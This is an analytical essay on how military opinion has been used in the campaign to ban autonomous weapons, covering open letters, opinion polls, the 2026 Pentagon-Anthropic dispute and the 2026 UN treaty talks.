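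It is hard to say how much of this was due to the generals. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) attributes earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties to partnerships between like-minded governments, UN agencies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations, but does not list retired officers among the partners. The officers probably made it easier for politicians to support a ban that others had organised.

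Military advice can also weaken a ban. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Those four countries and Finland then began to withdraw. Campaigners who ask people to trust soldiers' judgement about a weapon have to expect some soldiers to want it.

The comparison with landmines also has a technical weakness. *Military and killer robots*, a page on the Stop Killer Robots website, answers the claim that autonomous weapons would be precise by recalling that people once made similar claims for landmines and cluster munitions. This is a fair warning about optimistic promises, but an ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, whereas an autonomous weapon might distinguish a tank from a tractor. The generals of 1996 also had decades of evidence about what mines did, while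 officers who oppose autonomous weapons have to rely much more on prediction.

### How to approach an army

Two retired officers wrote a guide to working with the armed forces for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. One is John MacBride, the Canadian veteran whose essay appeals to the skills and morality of soldiers. The other, Lode Dewaegheneire, served for more than 30 years in the Belgian Air Force, flew helicopters and later advised Belgium's delegation to the UN in Geneva. He now advises Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign.

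MacBride and Dewaegheneire tell campaigners to approach serving officers through the chain of command. An officer who meets activists privately may get into trouble, and superiors who hear about it afterwards may refuse further contact. But an officer who speaks with permission will usually give the official position, so this approach is more likely to build trust with a military institution than to find serving officers who will criticise the institution's policy in public.

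For this reason the guide also recommends recruiting a retired senior officer as a "door knocker". A former general may know the people who run the defence ministry and can ask for a meeting that a charity would not get. He can also say things that his successors cannot. But he no longer has authority over what the armed forces buy, and at the meeting he may meet serving officers who disagree with him.

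The guide advises against using the phrase "killer robots" with a military audience. The label made little difference to the American public in Charli Carpenter's 2013 poll, but officers may react differently, because the phrase suggests a film and does not describe the real systems many of them work with. Campaigners can avoid the phrase in conversation, but officers will still see it in the campaign's name.

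Campaigners should also act before armed forces buy the weapons. Once an army has paid for a system, trained people to use it and written plans around it, a ban would mean giving up something it relies on. The ban on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for acting early. Governments agreed to it by consensus in 1995, before armies depended on the weapons.

This advice is sensible, but it makes the soldier's task harder, because an officer who objects early has no record of mistakes to point to. By the time a record exists, the weapons may be too well established to remove. It may already be late to act early in the United States, where the Pentagon has asked for a vast increase in spending on autonomous warfare, although some of the systems it would fund might still have human pilots.

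On its website, Stop Killer Robots frames several of its arguments in terms of military interests. It warns that autonomous weapons would disrupt the chain of command, raise the risk of friendly fire and make it hard to find out why an attack went wrong. It also stresses that it does not oppose military AI in general, or robots that dispose of bombs. Soldiers in the surveys likewise readily accepted machines that scout or perform routine tasks.

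Stop Killer Robots lists dependence on wireless communications as a danger of autonomous weapons, because an enemy can jam or hack the signal. This technical argument is less likely to persuade an officer who has served in Ukraine, because a drone flown by a remote pilot depends on its radio link far more than one that can finish an attack alone. Ukrainian crews use target lock for this reason. The campaign's point about false satellite-navigation signals is stronger, because such signals could lead either kind of drone off course.

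### "No military commander would want to cede control"

The guide's central message is that no commander wants to cede control. Stop Killer Robots words this slightly more carefully in public, writing that it is "our understanding" that no military commander would want to give up control on the battlefield to an autonomous weapon.

This is hard to defend as a statement about every commander. The retired general David Petraeus thinks people could come to trust machines with some targeting decisions, Commander Christi Montgomery considers the Navy's reluctance to let Aegis fire by itself increasingly dangerous, and the retired Marine colonel T. X. Hammes calls autonomous weapons the moral choice. The US Army let Patriot batteries run automatically during a war in 2003, so some commanders have done what the message says none would want to do.

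Campaigners could reply that these officers do not want to cede *control*, because they would still choose the weapon, the area and the rules. By that definition, however, a commander can release an autonomous weapon without ceding control, so the message is no longer an argument for a treaty. The message does support a treaty if control means approving or understanding each attack, but some officers clearly reject the message in that sense.

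Campaigners would have better evidence for the more modest claim that many officers want to keep some control over individual attacks, particularly when people might be killed. Most of the Australian cadets worried about losing human control, the American war-college officers trusted shared control most, and the US Navy has usually kept a person in the loop with Aegis.

This wording would also be safer in a meeting. An official who hears that *no* commander wants autonomous weapons needs only one counterexample to doubt the rest of the presentation, and the Pentagon can provide several. If campaigners admit that officers disagree, they can ask the official something more useful, such as which decisions officers in his own ministry would be willing to delegate, and against what kinds of target.

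### An open letter with 53 endorsements

MacBride also wrote an open letter for serving and retired military personnel to sign. Stop Killer Robots says the letter is meant to gather evidence that they support a ban. Mines Action Canada's *The military personnel's call for a ban on autonomous weapons* offers the letter in English and 14 translations, including Russian, Ukrainian, and simplified and traditional Chinese. A copy from 17 June 2026 showed 53 endorsements.

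Much of the letter repeats MacBride's essay, but it also addresses the argument that autonomous weapons would keep soldiers alive. MacBride accepts that they might if the enemy had nothing similar, but he thinks this advantage would disappear because "if one side has them so does another".

The reply does not settle the matter, because fewer soldiers might die on both sides if both armies sent machines to the front and kept their soldiers further back. But each army might also use its machines to hunt the other's soldiers, and then nobody would be safer. MacBride's point better supports a ban that both sides obey than one country giving up the weapons alone, since that country's soldiers would then face an enemy that still had the weapons.

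He also grants that machines do not get tired, angry or afraid, but replies that they are not accountable either, so they "could and would attack with impunity". This shifts the argument from performance, where he might lose, to responsibility. But a machine is not trying to escape punishment, and whether its commander would escape punishment depends on the law and on what the commander knew.

More than 20 million people serve in the world's armed forces, and many more have retired from them. Even if all 53 endorsements came from serving personnel, they would be fewer than three for every million. The letter is therefore not evidence of a large organised movement in the military, and MacBride's claim that "many in uniform" are seriously concerned needs other evidence.

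The count is also poor evidence that soldiers are content with the weapons. In the Australian survey, nearly half of more than 800 cadets were unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon. That is over 370 people from one training academy, about seven times as many as had endorsed a letter open to people worldwide. People who tell a researcher they object to a weapon may never hear of a petition against it, or may not want to sign one. Many countries also restrict political activity by serving personnel.

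The letter's wording may have put off others who share some of MacBride's concerns. It calls for a ban on any weapon "in which the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". Read literally, this includes the automatic mode of a gun that a ship uses as its last defence against missiles. A naval officer could oppose machines that hunt people and still refuse to give up that gun. Stop Killer Robots itself says it opposes a narrower set of weapons, those that attack people or lack meaningful human control.

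The letter is also out of date. It states that no country has yet fielded fully autonomous weapons, whereas Stop Killer Robots now says that such weapons have been tested or deployed, including in Ukraine. Someone who signed years ago supported banning a future weapon and might view one already in use differently.

Who signs probably matters more than how many sign. The landmine letter had only 15 signatories, but they included one of the most famous American generals alive. A defence minister cannot judge rank, nationality or experience from a count of 53. An endorsement from one recently retired chief of defence might help the campaign more than a thousand others.

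### How a poll became part of a legal argument

Campaigners have also used military opinion in a legal argument. *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report calling for a ban, cited the Martens Clause, which refers to the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners argue that if most people's consciences reject autonomous weapons, states should take that as a reason to prohibit them.

Opponents of a ban answered that public opinion is changeable and easily manipulated, and that it may reflect science fiction or self-interest more than conscience. Carpenter thought researchers could test this by asking people for their reasons, as she had in her 2013 poll.

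She took the results to the CCW talks in Geneva in May 2014, where she spoke at a side event as a consultant to Article 36, an organisation associated with the campaign. She writes in Good Authority that she was not there to take a position on the clause's value. She argued that if public conscience was relevant, someone should measure it.

Three of the four most common labels Carpenter gave to opponents' comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Very few people mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops or national security, and hardly any thought the weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. She concluded that opponents reasoned from principle and supporters mainly from interest.

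Military respondents strengthened this argument because they made it harder to blame the public's fears on ignorance. Carpenter summarised the poll again in 2016 and wrote that a majority of military personnel opposed the weapons, though probably very few of her respondents were on active duty.

Carpenter's sorting of the reasons is also a problem, because she treats the wish to save American soldiers as self-interest. A commander has a moral duty not to waste the lives of the people under his command, and a civilian who wants to spare someone else's son from combat is not being selfish either. If protecting troops counts as a moral reason, then the public was morally divided.

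Even a unanimous poll would leave open whether a weapon is lawful, because the clause does not state that a weapon becomes unlawful when most people dislike it. The clause also gives soldiers' consciences no extra weight, since it treats the public as a whole. Soldiers' opinions may still help to persuade a government that the public is well informed.

### The dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter

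In 2016 Horowitz published an experiment that cast doubt on how firm the opposition was. He asked some people a question much like Carpenter's, with no further information. He told others to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Opposition reportedly fell from 48% to 27% among people told to assume both. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

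Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. She objected that telling people about the weapons' advantages before asking their opinion leads them to an answer. She also pointed out that Horowitz had tested only favourable assumptions. He had not asked anyone to imagine that the weapons malfunctioned, slaughtered civilians or made wars more likely, although respondents to her own poll had raised such fears.

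Carpenter's most important objection was that the experiment measured what it would take for people to set a moral belief aside, not whether they held one. Someone may think torture is wrong and still say they would allow it if it were certain to stop a bomb. She also cited research in which most Americans opposed torture even in scenarios designed to favour it.

The comparison works only for people whose objection is based on principle. Others oppose autonomous weapons because they expect them to kill more civilians, and if they learn that the weapons kill fewer, they can change their minds without setting aside a moral belief. In the later experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, many participants favoured the autonomous drone once they read that it was safer for civilians. They were probably applying the same concern to new information.

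Carpenter is right that Horowitz's conditions were one-sided, and Rosendorf and colleagues did not fully correct this, because none of their groups read that the autonomous drone was the more dangerous one. However, Carpenter writes that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained *strongly* opposed after being told of the weapons' advantages, which is more than the 48% who opposed the weapons at all in the group that was told nothing. She also accepts that the information made people somewhat less averse. The two claims cannot both be true of the same overall sample, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its exact size.

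She also sees Horowitz's first group as confirming her own poll, since more people opposed the weapons than supported them. But opponents led by 29 points in her poll (55% to 26%) and by only ten in his (48% to 38%). Horowitz used a convenience sample, which might explain some of the difference. He continued the exchange on the same blog a week later.

Neither of them established what soldiers think. The experiment is still relevant to the military campaign because protecting troops is the advantage that matters most directly to soldiers. If that advantage changes civilians' minds, campaigners cannot assume that the military would still object given good evidence that the weapons save soldiers' lives.

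### Public attitudes in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they considered six military uses of AI on a scale from one to seven. The survey gives a broader picture of public opinion, but it did not separate out military respondents.

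The least popular use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". This fits the campaign's view that people will not accept machines that kill by themselves. But the average fell below four, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Elsewhere people were, on average, neutral or mildly favourable even towards this system.

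A 2019 campaign poll found much higher opposition, 61% across 26 countries, but its question differed too much from the one Jungherr and colleagues asked to show that opinion changed. They asked about a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable than a weapon that hunts people, and they expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger objections.

They also measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. People who agreed more strongly rated the autonomous system lower, but respondents' general opinion of AI mattered about four times as much. Someone who expected AI to help the economy and governments was much more likely to accept the weapon.

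This is a problem for the argument from public conscience. If attitudes to autonomous weapons depend so heavily on whether people like AI in general, they could change with the next popular product or scandal, much as opponents of a ban claimed in 2014. The link between principle and the rating shows that conscience plays some part, but a smaller one than campaigners might hope.

People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more willing to accept its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest some of them may fear being left behind by an enemy who has it. MacBride's remark that if one side has the weapons, the other does too could lead a reader to the same conclusion.

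### Former officers and the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 gave former officers an unusually public occasion to speak. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon quickly made a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

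Some former officers publicly took Anthropic's side. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* describes an open letter whose signatories included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral. Law professors, a trade union leader and members of think tanks also signed.

The signatories objected mainly to the government's treatment of an American company. They argued that the designation exists to keep out foreign adversaries and that using it against a domestic firm set a dangerous precedent. They also called concern about autonomous weapons mainstream. But a retired general could sign such a letter because he opposed the punishment, even if he was willing to buy the weapons from another company. The letter is better evidence that former officers wanted companies to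 be free to refuse than that they shared Anthropic's reasons for refusing.

Other people with defence experience asked Congress for limits on the weapons themselves. *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) names Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, among the signatories of a letter in June. The signatories warned that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. Carson and Beall had held posts in law and policy, so they could speak about how the Pentagon makes decisions but were not offering a field commander's view of combat.

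They also cited Vice President J.D. Vance, a former Marine, who had called for greater restrictions on AI in autonomous weapons. The letter refers to his speech to graduating Air Force cadets in May. He is probably the most prominent person with military service to argue for limits from inside the government.

In an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), religious leaders asked Congress to ensure that "the men and women of our Armed Forces" are always entrusted with the final decision. Their reason was the sanctity of human life, but presenting the limit as trust in soldiers gave members of Congress a way to support it without appearing to criticise the military. This framing also rests on the assumption that soldiers want to keep the decision, which the surveys only partly support.

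### The treaty talks of 2026

In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeated an appeal they had first made three years earlier for governments to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. As Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports, they warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines.

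Guterres and Spoljaric pointed out that scientists and engineers who develop the technology had raised the alarm, and argued that states cannot remain passive when its developers call for limits. Schwarzkopf and his colleagues had given the landmine campaign the authority of people who had used the weapon, whereas Guterres and Spoljaric cited the people who build autonomous weapons.

In October, most governments, 163 in all, supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations to begin. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were the five that voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

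The CCW held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations had asked the member states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. The organisations emphasised unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability, and cited the value of independent experts. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. The United States instead suggested taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU.

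The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that delegates then held much of the week's discussion informally behind closed doors. This left little opportunity for a veteran to address governments as part of a campaign delegation, as MacBride did in 2015.

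One diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, disagreed that one country was to blame and suggested that others were hiding behind Russia. The October vote supports him, since the United States and Israel had also voted against negotiations.

Early on 21 November, after a night of talks, delegates agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according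 to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

There is no visible sign that the campaign's military allies changed any government's position. The United States is the clearest test. Its vice president had called for restrictions and several former officials had supported them, but its delegation still opposed binding rules. Belgium co-sponsored the call for negotiations, and Dewaegheneire had once advised its delegation in Geneva. But Belgium had been the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by law, in 1995, so it might well have supported a treaty without him.

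Officers advise governments in private, so military influence is often hard to see. The strongest military influence on the talks may have come from serving officers who wanted to keep the weapons. The states that resisted binding rules included several of the most advanced developers of autonomous weapons, and their defence ministries presumably told their diplomats what they wanted to keep.

Ukraine complicates that explanation. Its forces depend on AI-guided drones more than almost any other army, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported or were prepared to accept a binding protocol. Ukrainian officials may have judged that a treaty would restrict Russia too, or that it would permit weapons like their own, in which a pilot chooses the target.

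The rules the Red Cross wants would also be easier for many officers to accept than the ban in MacBride's letter. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, but only restrict the rest. For example, a navy could still keep a gun that shoots down missiles. The cadets and officers in the surveys were most uneasy about machines that use lethal force independently, so campaigners could plausibly seek military support for these rules without claiming that all commanders agree.

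Supporters of a treaty also have ways around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that 65 members of the CCW, a bare majority, could call a negotiating conference open to every state. Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over landmines. Either route could produce a treaty that Russia would refuse to sign, and Ukrainian officers would then have to advise their government whether to accept limits that did not bind the Russian forces facing them.
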